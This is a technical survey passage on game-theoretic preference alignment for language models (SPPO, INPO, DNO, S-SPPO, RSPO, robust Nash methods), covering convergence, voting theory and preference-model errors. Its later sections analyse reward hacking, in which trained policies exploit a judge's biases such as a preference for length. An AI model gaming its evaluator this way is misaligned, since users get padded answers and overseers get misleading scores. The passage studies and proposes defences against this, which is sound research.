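KL(uniform ‖ π_{t+1}) = KL(uniform ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})

Each step carries the policy outward by the length of the step. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it.

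| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(uniform ‖ π) | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.070 | 65% |
| After 1 round | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.075 | 65% |
| After 24 rounds | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Average of the first 24 policies | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.002 | 52% |

The latest policy circles the equilibrium at a growing distance, while the average of the policies over a cycle lies close to it. Anyone who deploys the latest policy gets the result in the 79% row. The same sequence of policies would appear at η = 3 in the earlier example with three people, where each majority is two to one.

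INPO's anchor can stop the spiral if the steps are small enough. Suppose π_ref is uniform. Close to the equilibrium, one exact INPO round multiplies deviations by

√((1−ητ)² + η²/12)

This is below 1 only if η < 2τ/(τ² + 1/12). At τ = 0.1 the limit is about 2.1. At τ = 1/600 it is 0.04, and the published η is 5,000 times that. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' theorem, because the residual term in their bound is very large at such a large constant step.

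### What three rounds can inherit

At η = 1000, the η/8 term in the bound for the average policy is 125. A win rate can exceed 1/2 by at most 1/2, so the bound is uninformative. For a competitor D nats from π_1, even the best η gives a bound of √(D/(2T)), which at T = 3 is informative only if D is below 1.5. A competitor that gives only the best tenth of π_1's responses is 2.3 nats away. The bound limits that competitor's win rate against the average policy to 60% only after about 115 rounds at η = 0.4.

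INPO's bound is no more informative at the published penalty weight. With τ = 1/600 and T = 3, it allows a distance of 2.9 million nats, even with the shrinking steps the theorem assumes. The formula for π* implies that the starting model is already far closer, with KL(π* ‖ π_ref) at most 1/(2τ), or 300 nats.

The method can still work when the bound is vacuous. If preferences contain no cycle, the rounds can make progress much faster than in the worst case. With two responses, three exact INPO rounds at ητ = 1/3 move the log-odds about 70% of the way to their equilibrium value (1 − (2/3)³). In the same setting, SPPO and DNO keep shifting probability towards the better response.

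In rock-paper-scissors, where preferences form a cycle, three exact rounds at η = 1000 from the same starting point produce a policy that loses every game to rock. The policy is all paper after the first round and all scissors after the second and third.

Real training probably avoids such jumps because the policy cannot reach most targets at this step size, but training then no longer follows the update that the theorems cover.

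Improvement over the previous round is the guarantee that holds up best. It holds for the exact update at η = 1000, and also for the policy that SPPO's loss favours at very large η, which gives probability only to responses that win more than half the time against π_t. Over three rounds, the guarantee can therefore cover three comparisons between consecutive policies, each under the preference model used in training. It does not establish that no other policy beats the final one.

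### Methods whose latest policy converges

The spiral arises because each update responds to the old policy, which has changed by the time the update is complete. Suppose the win rates came from the new policy instead:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_{t+1}))

The *proximal point* method measures win rates against the next policy, π_{t+1}, instead of the current one, π_t. In rock-paper-scissors, the distance to the uniform policy then shrinks each round instead of growing, and it shrinks by KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t). In any other preference game, the distance to an equilibrium falls by at least that much, at any step size. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* builds on this method. Because π_{t+1} appears on both sides of the update, each round is itself a penalised game, with π_t as the reference policy and a penalty weight of 1/η, and the method needs an inner loop to solve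 it.

*Extragradient* methods approximate this by taking a trial step from π_t using win rates against π_t, then returning to π_t and taking the real step using win rates against the trial policy. In the example, the trial policy is (0.473, 0.347, 0.180), and the real step gives (0.462, 0.349, 0.189). This reduces the distance from 0.070 to 0.065 nats, whereas the plain update increased it. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) applies this idea to language models. Each round needs two sets of win rates, and for a language model the trial policy may require its own training run.

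*Optimistic* mirror descent needs only one new set of win rates per round because it uses the latest set as a forecast of the next. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) applies it to the preference game.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) keeps a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, the "magnet", and is designed to avoid storing and running many past policies. Its latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game at a linear rate: the bound on its distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor every round. This is much faster than the 1/T rate for Nash-MD and INPO. However, the step size must stay below a constant times the penalty weight, so a weak penalty still requires many rounds of small updates.

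How much these refinements matter depends on how cyclic the preferences are. If P(y ≻ y') equals 1/2 plus the difference between the two responses' scores, the gap between two responses' win rates is the same against every opponent. The best reply to any policy in the penalised game is then the equilibrium, so one exact step reaches it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) measures how far preferences depart from this additive form and uses this to bound the convergence rate of mirror descent. When the departure is small enough, the algorithm can drop its penalty for leaving π_t and still converge at a geometric rate.

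Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, avoid retraining. For each prompt, they sample N responses from a fixed model, compare every pair and solve the small game among those N, either exactly by linear programming or by optimistic mirror descent. Each round of mirror descent is a few operations on a table of numbers, so hundreds of rounds take little compute and averaging all the policies is easy. Their theorem uses a step size equivalent to η = 0.5 and, for 50 responses and a target accuracy of 0.1 (before a constant factor), gives 84 rounds. The method can use these theoretical settings because it doesn't retrain the model. However, the result is an equilibrium only among the sampled responses, and its quality depends on the preference model's accuracy and on what the base model samples.

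### The case for the equilibrium as a goal

Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and B always beats C. A is therefore a *Condorcet winner*, a response that beats every other one by majority, and the only equilibrium of the unpenalised game is to always choose A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if there are no exact ties, the game has an equilibrium on a single response if and only if a Condorcet winner exists, and that this equilibrium is unique.

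A reward model can rank a different response first, because an ideal Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate in the comparison data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) identifies this average with the *Borda score* of voting theory. If A, B and C appear equally often, their scores are 57%, 63% and 30%, so B ranks first.

B's lead comes from its easy wins over C. If C makes up a share c of the opponents, A's win rate minus B's is 0.1 − 0.5c, so B leads only when c is above 20%. Adding paraphrases of C to the data would therefore raise B's win rate relative to A's, even if nobody's opinion of A or B changed. Halpern and colleagues treat this sensitivity to near-duplicates as a particular danger for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. Self-play starts with the same bias, so B gains on A at first,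 but A overtakes B after C becomes rare.

Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium mixes several responses. They all belong to the *Smith set*, the smallest group whose members all beat every response outside it. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) connects the equilibrium to *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that picks a response at random using the equilibrium probabilities. In one experiment with cyclic preferences over three colours, a model trained with a method based on this rule named each colour about 33% of the time.

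Mixing can also make the result more stable. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose pooled preferences form a cycle. When the types are almost equally common, a shift of a fraction of a percent in their shares can switch the reward-maximising policy from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium probabilities barely change. This advantage is specific to cycles. With only two responses, the unpenalised equilibrium also jumps from one to the other as support passes 50%.

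### Preference strength and minority views

The same example supports the opposite conclusion, because everyone ranks B first or second, while 40% of people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda score favours broadly acceptable responses and marks down polarising ones, at the risk of blandness. B may well be the better answer for an assistant that serves everyone, but the equilibrium policy never gives it.

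When there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium also ignores the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% one. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the win probability in the game with a general payoff and ask which payoffs still select the Condorcet winner. The only requirement is a weak one, that the payoff for a tie be higher than for any losing probability and no higher than for any winning one. They present this as robustness, since a preference model can misjudge every margin and still lead to the right response if it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers in each pair.

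Preference probabilities retain some information about how strongly people prefer one option, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Suppose 51% of people prefer a to b by a utility gap of 0.1, 49% prefer b by a gap of 3, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model. Then a wins only 29% of comparisons, so the equilibrium is b, which the smaller group strongly prefers.

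*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) builds on this kind of model. It defines *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. If k measures how sharply people's choices respond to utility, learning the Nash equilibrium has a distortion of about k/2, which is the best possible. Without a KL penalty, RLHF and DPO have a distortion of at least about k. With one, their distortion can grow exponentially in k or be unbounded, depending on how the comparison pairs were sampled. This is the best argument that the equilibrium gives people good average utility, but it concerns the worst case. It also relies on individual choices being noisy, because slight and intense preferences would produce identical data if everyone chose with certainty.

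Using the log-odds, log [P/(1−P)], as the payoff can restore the strength of the tilt. Shi and colleagues show that log-odds, like win probabilities, keep the equilibrium within the Smith set. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal r(y) − r(y'), and the penalised equilibrium becomes the reward-tilted distribution with β = τ. The flattening of 22,026 to 1.65 in the earlier table therefore comes from using bounded win rates as the payoff, and a game can have an equilibrium without this flattening.

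Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives no probability to an answer that 40% of people prefer when 60% prefer the only alternative. A penalty gives the minority answer some probability, but no single penalty weight τ makes that probability proportional for every split. If π_ref gives both answers equally often, the equilibrium odds of the majority answer are exp((p − 1/2)/τ), where p is the share of people who prefer it. These odds match a 60/40 split at τ = 0.25 and a 90/10 split at τ = 0.18. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in games without a penalty, no smooth payoff guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to a target policy that reflects the full spread of preferences, even when those preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model.

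With a penalty and τ = 1, the log-odds payoff does give proportional odds of p/(1−p) between two answers. But this again requires π_ref to produce both answers equally often, and a language model's starting probabilities depend much more on its training data and the length of each answer than on how many people hold a view.

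## How mistakes of the preference model enter the policy

Self-play works in chess because the rules determine the winner without error, whereas the preference game relies on a preference model that can be wrong. The same model scores both players' answers, so an answer that exploits one of its errors wins, and the opponent's best reply is to exploit the error too. The equilibrium guarantees in the previous section therefore hold under the model's estimated probabilities, P̂, but not necessarily under people's actual preferences, P, which are what developers care about.

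### A small bias over many rounds

Suppose two answers to a prompt are equally good, so people choose each half the time, but the preference model gives the longer one a 55% chance of winning. By the formula in the previous section, T exact rounds of SPPO or DNO then multiply the longer answer's odds by

exp(0.05 · ηT)

At η = 10, the factor is 4.5 after three rounds and 148 after ten, and it grows without limit. With INPO's fixed anchor, it levels off at exp(0.05/τ), which is 1.65 at τ = 0.1, 148 at τ = 0.01, and about 10^13 at the published τ = 1/600.

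Real policies write answers of many lengths, which gives the bias more room. Suppose answer lengths follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and each extra word adds b to the probability of winning. An answer of L words then has a win rate of 1/2 + b · (L − m). One exact round keeps the spread of lengths the same and raises the mean by

η · b · s²

With s = 100 words, an advantage of one percentage point per 100 extra words and η = 10, answers grow by 10 words in every round, because the comparison is always with the current average. If the average rises from 300 to 400 words, a 400-word answer loses its advantage and a 500-word answer gains the same one. A fixed reward that levelled off at 500 words would eventually stop the growth, but a pairwise preference for the longer answer need not level off anywhere. An anchor stops the growth when the average is b · s²/τ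 above the reference policy's average, which is 100 words here at τ = 0.01 and 600 words at τ = 1/600.

The win rates used in training average 50% however long the answers have become, so they do not reveal the drift toward longer answers. Comparing the new policy with an old one under the same preference model does not reveal the mistake either, because the model favors longer answers and gives the new policy a higher win rate.

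### Extreme scores and consistent biases

Win rates do limit the damage from extreme overscoring of a rare answer, because they can't exceed 1. Suppose the reference policy writes a garbled answer once in a million samples, and a reward model mistakenly scores it at 50 while every other answer scores 0. With β = 1, the reward-tilted distribution gives the garbled answer nearly all the probability, since e^50 far outweighs one in a million. The worst a preference model can do is predict that the garbled answer wins every comparison. If the other answers are equally good, its lead in win rate is then 1/2. At τ = 0.1, its odds at equilibrium are e^5 in a million, or about 0.00015.

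The protection depends on the penalty as well as the bound. At τ = 1/600, the same lead multiplies the odds by e^300, more than enough for the garbled answer to dominate the policy. Without any anchor, the garbled answer reaches even odds after 28 exact rounds at η = 1.

Bounded win rates protect much less against a small bias that affects many comparisons than against an isolated error. If length alone adds five percentage points to an answer's win rate, even an answer that beats every rival on its merits has a lead only ten times as large, because a win rate can exceed 50% by at most 50 points. With unbounded rewards, a difference in quality could outweigh the bias by any factor. The policy also learns a consistent bias more easily than an isolated error, because averaging over prompts cancels sampling noise but not the bias.

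### How much an error can cost

A short argument limits the damage. Suppose P̂ is within ε of P for every pair of responses, and let π̂ be an equilibrium policy of the game without a KL penalty, computed with P̂. Averaging over pairs cannot enlarge the error, so for any competitor μ,

P(π̂ ≻ μ) ≥ P̂(π̂ ≻ μ) − ε ≥ 1/2 − ε

If the preference model is never off by more than five percentage points, its equilibrium policy wins at least 45% of comparisons against any competitor under people's true preferences. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds, and it is nearly tight. If people choose b over a 55% of the time but the model puts a's win rate at 50.1%, an error of 5.1 points, the equilibrium policy always answers a and wins only 45% of comparisons against b.

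With a KL penalty, the same steps give

P(π̂ ≻ μ) ≥ 1/2 − ε − τ · KL(μ ‖ π_ref)

At τ = 1/600, a competitor 30 nats from the reference policy costs at most another five points.

The bound limits the loss in win rate, which can stay small while behaviour changes completely. In the example of two equally good answers, a policy that always gives the longer one still wins half the time under people's preferences, so the bias causes no loss in win rate even if readers have to read twice as much.

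The condition that the error is small *everywhere* is hard to meet. Measured accuracy is an average over familiar pairs. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of the responses in the test data, so that it appears in about 2% of the pairs. A preference model could be wrong by 50 points on all of those pairs, and this would add only one point to its average error. If the errors favour that kind of answer, training makes it more common, so the once-rare mistake becomes common too. More generally, when answers have equal true win rates, each round raises the probability of those that the model overrates.

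### Which comparisons the data must cover

The proof of the bound uses the preference model's error only on pairs with one response from π̂ and one from the competitor μ. The model therefore needs to be accurate when comparing π̂'s responses with any response a competitor might produce, but its errors on pairs of responses that π̂ never produces don't affect the bound.

The matching condition for games is *unilateral coverage*: the data must cover an equilibrium and every way one player alone could depart from it. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) cites earlier results showing that this condition is necessary and sufficient for guarantees in two-player zero-sum games played over several steps. It is stricter than the condition for a single learner with a fixed reward, who needs data covering only the best policy. A cautious algorithm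 can then recover that policy by assuming the worst about anything the data don't cover. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that data covering only the equilibrium policy are not enough to learn even an approximate equilibrium from preferences.

Suppose the equilibrium always answers A, and the data contain only A answers. These data would be the same whether A beats B or B beats A, so no algorithm can determine from them whether A is the equilibrium.

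*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) turns the cautious approach into an algorithm for language models. The algorithm fits a preference model to a fixed dataset and also keeps every other preference model that the data cannot rule out. It then scores each policy by its worst result against any opponent under any of these models, and picks the policy with the best score. The error guarantee includes a coefficient that resembles unilateral coverage, and the paper concludes that this coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios". This is unsurprising, because a competing policy can produce any text.

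Fresh samples from the current policy help it fit its targets but do not solve this problem by themselves. PairRM stays the same in all three SPPO rounds, and nobody checks its judgements of the new answers. Coverage improves only if new human labels or a more reliable judge correct the preference model on the kinds of answers the policy now produces.

Another option is to limit how far the policy can move, and the choice of distance matters. The *chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) itself instead of its logarithm:

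χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − 1, averaged over responses y from π

Fix a competitor, and let e(y) be the model's error in the win rate of y against it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

|average of e(y) under π| ≤ √( (1 + χ²) · average of e(y)² under π_ref )

A policy that chooses evenly among the top 1% of the reference policy's responses has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats, but its 1 + χ² is 100. A root-mean-square error of five points on the reference policy's responses could then become an error of 50 points. This inequality is one reason to penalise χ² directly, and *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) credits Huang and colleagues' 2024 work on chi-squared preference optimisation with stressing the theoretical importance of this penalty. The inequality covers only the policy's side of the comparison. The preference model must also be accurate about the competitor's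 responses, and no penalty on the policy ensures that.

### Answers that grow longer

Length is the most visible sign that a policy may be exploiting its judge. In the original DNO experiments, the starting model's answers to the training prompts averaged 162 words. The average rose to 671 after one round, then fell to 361 after the next. In a variant where only the teacher's answers could win, it rose only to 359 words, then fell to 256. Much of the growth therefore seems to have come from letting the student's own long answers count as winners.

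A constant preference for longer answers does not explain the fall in length from 671 words to 361. The judge's scoring scale rewarded conciseness, which may have limited growth in length once answers became very long. The prompts also differed between rounds, and later rounds needed a lower learning rate.

Tsai and colleagues saw no such recovery when they re-implemented DNO with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives average answer lengths on AlpacaEval prompts, in characters.

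| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,237 | 3,281 | 3,626 | 3,786 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,375 | 2,424 | 5,365 | 7,506 |

The average length of the Llama answers overstates the typical change. The median answer after the third round had 2,796 characters, and about 5% of answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit. When Mistral Large replaced GPT-4o as the judge, the Mistral student's answers reached 8,264 characters after a single round. Length also varied widely between four Llama runs that differed mainly in the number of samples per prompt. Their final averages ranged from 2,700 to 5,324 characters and did not consistently rise or fall with the number of samples.

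Longer answers are not necessarily worse, and both models' length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o rose in every round. Tsai and colleagues point out that length growth alone does not demonstrate reward hacking, although reward hacking would produce it. Comparing answers of equal length would help to distinguish reward hacking from real improvement.

The preference model may not be the only cause of the growth in output length. Tsai and colleagues cite evidence that a contrastive loss such as DPO's can widen the gap between winner and loser by making outputs longer. If so, an unbiased preference model would not completely stop the growth.

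### Whether SPPO over-optimised PairRM

*Over-optimisation* means a policy's score under the preference model keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. Wu and colleagues reported a fairly clear case in one of their baselines. They trained Mistral-7B for three rounds with iterative IPO, using PairRM to choose the pairs. PairRM ranked each new IPO model above the previous one, but the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell from 23.78 to 21.08 and then to 20.06.

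PairRM also preferred the third-round IPO model to the third-round SPPO model, while the AlpacaEval judge ranked them the other way round.

| Third-round model | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | 20.06 | 22.47 | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 28.53 | 31.02 | 2,163 |

Wu and colleagues believe that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for long answers, and that the multiplicative-weights update protected SPPO from doing the same. The first claim is plausible, but the second has less support, because at η = 1000 the SPPO targets are mostly unreachable and the learning rate probably determines how far the policy moves. Wu and colleagues also chose the hyperparameters of SPPO, DPO and IPO by PairRM win rate on held-out prompts, which favoured settings that exploit PairRM's errors.

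The SPPO paper gives a further argument that SPPO did not over-optimise PairRM. For each test prompt, PairRM ranked 16 sampled answers and the top one was kept. This raised the length-controlled score of every model tested, including SPPO's, so PairRM could still pick out better answers.

| Model | LC gain from best of 16 | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 5.34 | 1,676 | 1,529 |
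| SPPO, round 1 | 3.92 | 1,855 | 1,901 |
| SPPO, round 2 | 4.34 | 2,019 | 2,035 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 3.60 | 2,163 | 2,174 |
| Snorkel (iterative DPO) | 3.58 | 2,736 | 2,616 |

The test cannot support that conclusion. It compares 16 answers from the same policy, so any fault they all share cancels out. If training has made every answer 500 characters too long, PairRM can still pick the best of 16 overlong answers. The Snorkel model, which other developers trained with DPO and PairRM, gives the longest answers in the table, yet it gains as much from re-ranking as third-round SPPO does. Either the length is harmless or the test doesn't detect the harm. Wu and colleagues report no re-ranking result for the IPO models, where a failure would have been most informative.

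The lengths also complicate the explanation for IPO. PairRM chose answers about 9% shorter than average from the untrained model, shorter than average from Snorkel, and 1% to 2% longer than average from SPPO. A strong general preference for length should have shown up in these choices. PairRM may favour length only in some comparisons, such as those between answers from different models, or it may have favoured some other feature of IPO's answers. The loss could also have lengthened them independently of PairRM.

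A better test is to follow an independent judge's score as training continues. On Mistral-7B, SPPO's length-controlled score rose in each of its three published rounds, so there was no over-optimisation by this measure yet. Tang and colleagues repeated the training for nine rounds, and the score peaked at 29.17 in the third. They suspect over-optimisation, but overfitting to the prompts is another possible cause, since nine rounds on the same 60,000 prompts would use each prompt several times.

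### Large margins between similar answers

Chen and colleagues trace SPPO's instability to the large margins that PairRM often gives to nearly identical answers. They found this pattern with three text-embedding models. A policy trained on such margins may learn whatever superficial detail decided the comparison.

Chen and colleagues link this fault to SPPO's results on Llama-3-8B. Over three rounds, its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 31.73 to 38.77, while its Arena-Hard score fell from 31.0 to 30.1 and then to 29.8. Its MT-Bench score fell from 8.01 to 7.93. They call the Arena-Hard result a severe collapse, which is too strong, because a score near 30% on 500 prompts has a standard error of about two points, more than the whole fall. On Mistral-7B, SPPO's Arena-Hard score rose in every round, from 18.7 to 23.3. Still, the Llama results show that a seven-point gain on one benchmark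 need not carry over to another.

S-SPPO, a proposed remedy, shrinks win rates towards 1/2 when the two answers are similar. At a similarity of 0.9, the 55% in the length example becomes 50.5%. The odds then grow as exp(0.005 · ηT), so the policy takes ten times as many rounds to reach the same odds. S-SPPO has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, so it delays the effect of a consistent bias without limiting it. With such a penalty, the shrinkage would matter much more, because at τ = 0.01 the odds would stop at 1.65 instead of 148.

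Shrinking many targets towards zero could leave the model with too little to learn from. S-SPPO therefore adds a second term to the loss:

λ · h(y_w) · h(y_l)

Here h(y) is the model's final internal representation of a response y, scaled to length one. The dot product of the winner's and loser's vectors is large when they point in similar directions, so minimising it pushes them apart. Chen and colleagues tested the parts separately on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

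| Shrunken targets | Representation term | LC win rate, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 44.79 |
| Yes | No | 46.16 |
| No | Yes | 45.20 |
| Yes | Yes | 47.46 |

The full method's gain of 2.67 points is small enough that differences between runs could explain it. The full method reached 46.9, 47.5 and 47.7 with three different embedding models, which makes the gain somewhat more convincing. The separate contributions of 1.37 and 0.41 points are too small to interpret from single runs.

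S-SPPO did not make answers shorter. Its final Llama answers averaged 2,287 characters, compared with 2,128 for SPPO. This fits its design, because a long answer and a short one usually differ enough in content for S-SPPO to keep most of the margin between them.

Chen and colleagues respond to the objection that a single wrong digit can matter by arguing that similarity changes only the size of a target, never the choice of winner, so the worst outcome is slower learning. With Llama, S-SPPO scored 78.9% on the mathematics test GSM8K and SPPO scored 78.2%. With Mistral, the two methods scored almost the same. These results rule out serious harm, but the training prompts were mostly general requests, so few pairs would have differed in just one digit.

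The theory behind the method is less reassuring. The proof that the modified game stays constant-sum assumes that each comparison shrinks by its own similarity, but the trained version shrinks a response's average win rate by a single factor. Another result bounds the representation term's effect on the equilibrium's guarantee at 2λM, where M is the largest value the term can take. M is 1 for unit-length vectors, so with the λ = 1 used in training, the bound is 2, which is larger than any possible loss in win rate.

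### Penalising departure from the starting model

RSPO adds a penalty for leaving the reference policy directly to the SPPO loss:

E[( log [π(y)/π_t(y)] − η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2) )²] + λ · R(π, π_ref)

Tang and colleagues argue that the reference policy is a useful guide because PairRM is less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. INPO's anchor can measure distance only by KL(π ‖ π_ref), which they call *reverse KL*, while R can be any of several measures. *Forward KL*, which is KL(π_ref ‖ π), grows when the policy stops giving answers that the reference policy often gives. They also tried χ².

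The table shows results for Mistral-7B after three rounds. Self-BLEU measures the overlap in wording among 16 answers to the same prompt, so a lower value means more variety.

| Penalty | LC win rate | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.53 | 0.758 |
| χ² | 29.97 | 0.739 |
| Reverse KL | 34.21 | 0.691 |
| Forward and reverse KL | 35.44 | 0.714 |

The gain of nearly seven points is large compared with the usual differences between runs. On Llama-3-8B, reverse KL raised the score from 38.77 to 43.66, but the gain on Gemma-2B was only 1.3 points. Tang and colleagues tuned the penalty for each base model and left SPPO at its default settings, so the comparison somewhat favours RSPO.

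It is less clear that the penalty works by limiting exploitation of PairRM. A penalty that simply held the policy near its starting point should have shortened answers, since the reference policy's averaged 1,676 characters. But the best Mistral model's answers averaged 2,286 characters, slightly more than SPPO's 2,163. A stronger reverse KL penalty made answers longer still. Forward KL shortened them but also lowered the raw win rate, which is why Tang and colleagues combined the two.

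The size of the penalty raises a similar doubt. If the policy stops changing under the loss above with reverse KL, setting the gradient to zero gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2η · P̂(y ≻ π*) / λ)

This is the equilibrium of the penalised game with τ = λ/(2η). The best Mistral run used λ = 0.5 for reverse KL. If the code uses the loss as written with SPPO's η = 1000, τ is 1/4000, and a bias of five percentage points could multiply the odds by e^200. Such a weak penalty would hardly restrain the final policy, so its benefit over three rounds probably comes from how it changes the path of training. Some implementations divide the squared error by η², which would make the same λ a million times stronger relative to that error. Reporting the KL divergence from the reference policy after each round would show which case applies.

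Tang and colleagues also replaced PairRM with GPM-8B, a preference model about 20 times as large, but the score on Llama-3-8B rose by only 0.44 points. Perhaps the penalty had already removed most of the harm from PairRM's errors, or perhaps the larger model has similar biases. AlpacaEval may also not reflect the improvement.

### Training against the worst plausible preference model

The ε bound takes an equilibrium policy and asks how badly it could do. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, make the worst case the training objective. The opponent chooses both a competing policy ν and a set of preference probabilities p:

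maximise over π the minimum over ν and p of P_p(π ≻ ν) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(ν ‖ π_ref)

The probabilities p must stay close to the preference model's estimates. For each pair of responses, p and the estimate are treated as the biases of two coins, and the KL divergences between the coins, summed over all pairs, may not exceed a budget ρ. If the true preferences are within this budget, the policy's win rate against any competitor is at least the value of this game, apart from the penalty terms.

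The two answers from the start of the section show the effect. Suppose ρ is 0.02, just enough to change the model's 55% to 45%, and there is no KL penalty. The ordinary equilibrium always gives the longer answer and has a worst-case win rate of 45%. The robust policy gives the longer answer about 75% of the time, so it relies less on the model's narrow preference, and its worst-case win rate is slightly higher, at 46.3%.

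The budget has to grow with the number of responses. Shifting one even comparison by five percentage points uses 0.005 of the budget, and shifting all 28 comparisons among eight responses uses 0.14. No finite budget covers a uniform bias across all possible texts, so the language-model version limits the average amount used per sampled pair instead. For nearly even answers, an average of 0.01 allows shifts of about seven points, and 0.05 allows about 16.

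Finding the worst probabilities and the worst competitor together is computationally hard, so Ahmed and colleagues replace the strict limit on divergence with a penalty of γ per unit. Their algorithm updates the policy, its competitor, the probabilities and γ together. The average policy falls short of the best robust value by at most a term of order 1/√T plus ργ_min, where γ_min is the smallest penalty allowed. The proof requires τγ_min to be at least 1/4. At τ = 0.05 and ρ = 0.2, the ργ_min term could therefore be as large as 1, which is the full range of a win rate, so the bound would be uninformative. An additional condition removes this term, but their experiments do not test the guarantee.

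The experiments used 60 artificial games, each with a cycle of three responses in which one preference was very slight and two were strong. Compared with training on the estimated preferences alone, training with ρ = 0.2 raised the worst-case value in all 60 games, by 0.031 on average. However, when the actual error was small, policies trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse than those trained on the estimated preferences alone.

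A second experiment used film-review continuations and three simulated groups of readers, one preferring detailed text, one concise and one balanced. Mixing the groups in different proportions changed the overall preferences. The robust policy beat the ordinary one under at least 77% of the mixtures in every setting, and the smallest training budgets worked best. This percentage does not show how large the robust policy's advantage was.

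In the most realistic test, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts, with PairRM as the preference model. Three other language models then compared its summaries with those of a model trained with Nash-MD.

| Budget ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma-4 | Nemotron-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

With 1,000 prompts, the standard error is about 1.6 points, so five of the six results are clear wins and one is a tie. Since none of the three judges was used in training, the summaries must have improved in ways that do not depend on PairRM's particular errors. The cause is less certain because the robust method also trains its opponent as a separate model, whereas Nash-MD's opponent is a mixture of the current and reference policies. An ablation with the trained opponent and a budget of zero would separate the effects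 of the two changes.

PairRM's preferences in this experiment were close to a single ranking. Only 1.4% of triples formed a cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit differed from PairRM by about three percentage points per pair. An ordinary reward model could therefore make most of the same errors, including any bias towards length. Guarding against errors in every direction is an inefficient way to correct a bias whose direction developers already know. They could instead estimate the effect of length and subtract it from the preference probabilities before training, much as length-controlled AlpacaEval does when scoring.

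## What the training comparisons show

SPPO, INPO and DNO all raised the benchmark scores of the models they trained. But each method combines fresh answers from the current policy, an annotator that judges them, a rule for selecting pairs and a loss, and a model's improvement reflects all of these. Isolating the effect of win-rate targets requires a baseline that differs only in its targets. The published experiments, which only partly meet this condition, suggest that SPPO's loss adds a few points over repeated DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, but differences in tuning can change a score by as much.

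The table gives the main length-controlled (LC) win rates after three rounds. All the runs date from 2024, including those that Tsai and colleagues published in November 2026.

| Method | Starting model | Annotator | Judge | Start | End | DPO baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM | GPT-4 Turbo | 17.11 | 28.53 | 22.30 (iterative) |
| INPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 8B pairwise model | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0 | 42.6 | 28.5 (iterative) |
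| DNO | Orca-2.5 (7B) | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 10.76 | 22.59 | 19.49 (offline) |
| DNO, re-implemented | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 31.71 | 45.32 | 37.02 (offline) |
| DNO, re-implemented | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 6.77 | 18.44 | 7.05 (offline) |

Scores are comparable only within a row or between the last two rows, which used GPT-4o as the opponent instead of GPT-4 Turbo. These models and judges are now much weaker than the best available, so the results are useful mainly for comparing methods.

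### SPPO against two DPO runs

Wu and colleagues ran their own iterative DPO baseline. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) notes that this baseline replaces the SPPO loss and leaves the other components unchanged. SPPO scored 24.79, 26.89 and 28.53 in its three rounds, and DPO scored 23.81, 24.23 and 22.30. The gap grew from about one point after the first round to about six after the third, partly because DPO's score fell in the third round.

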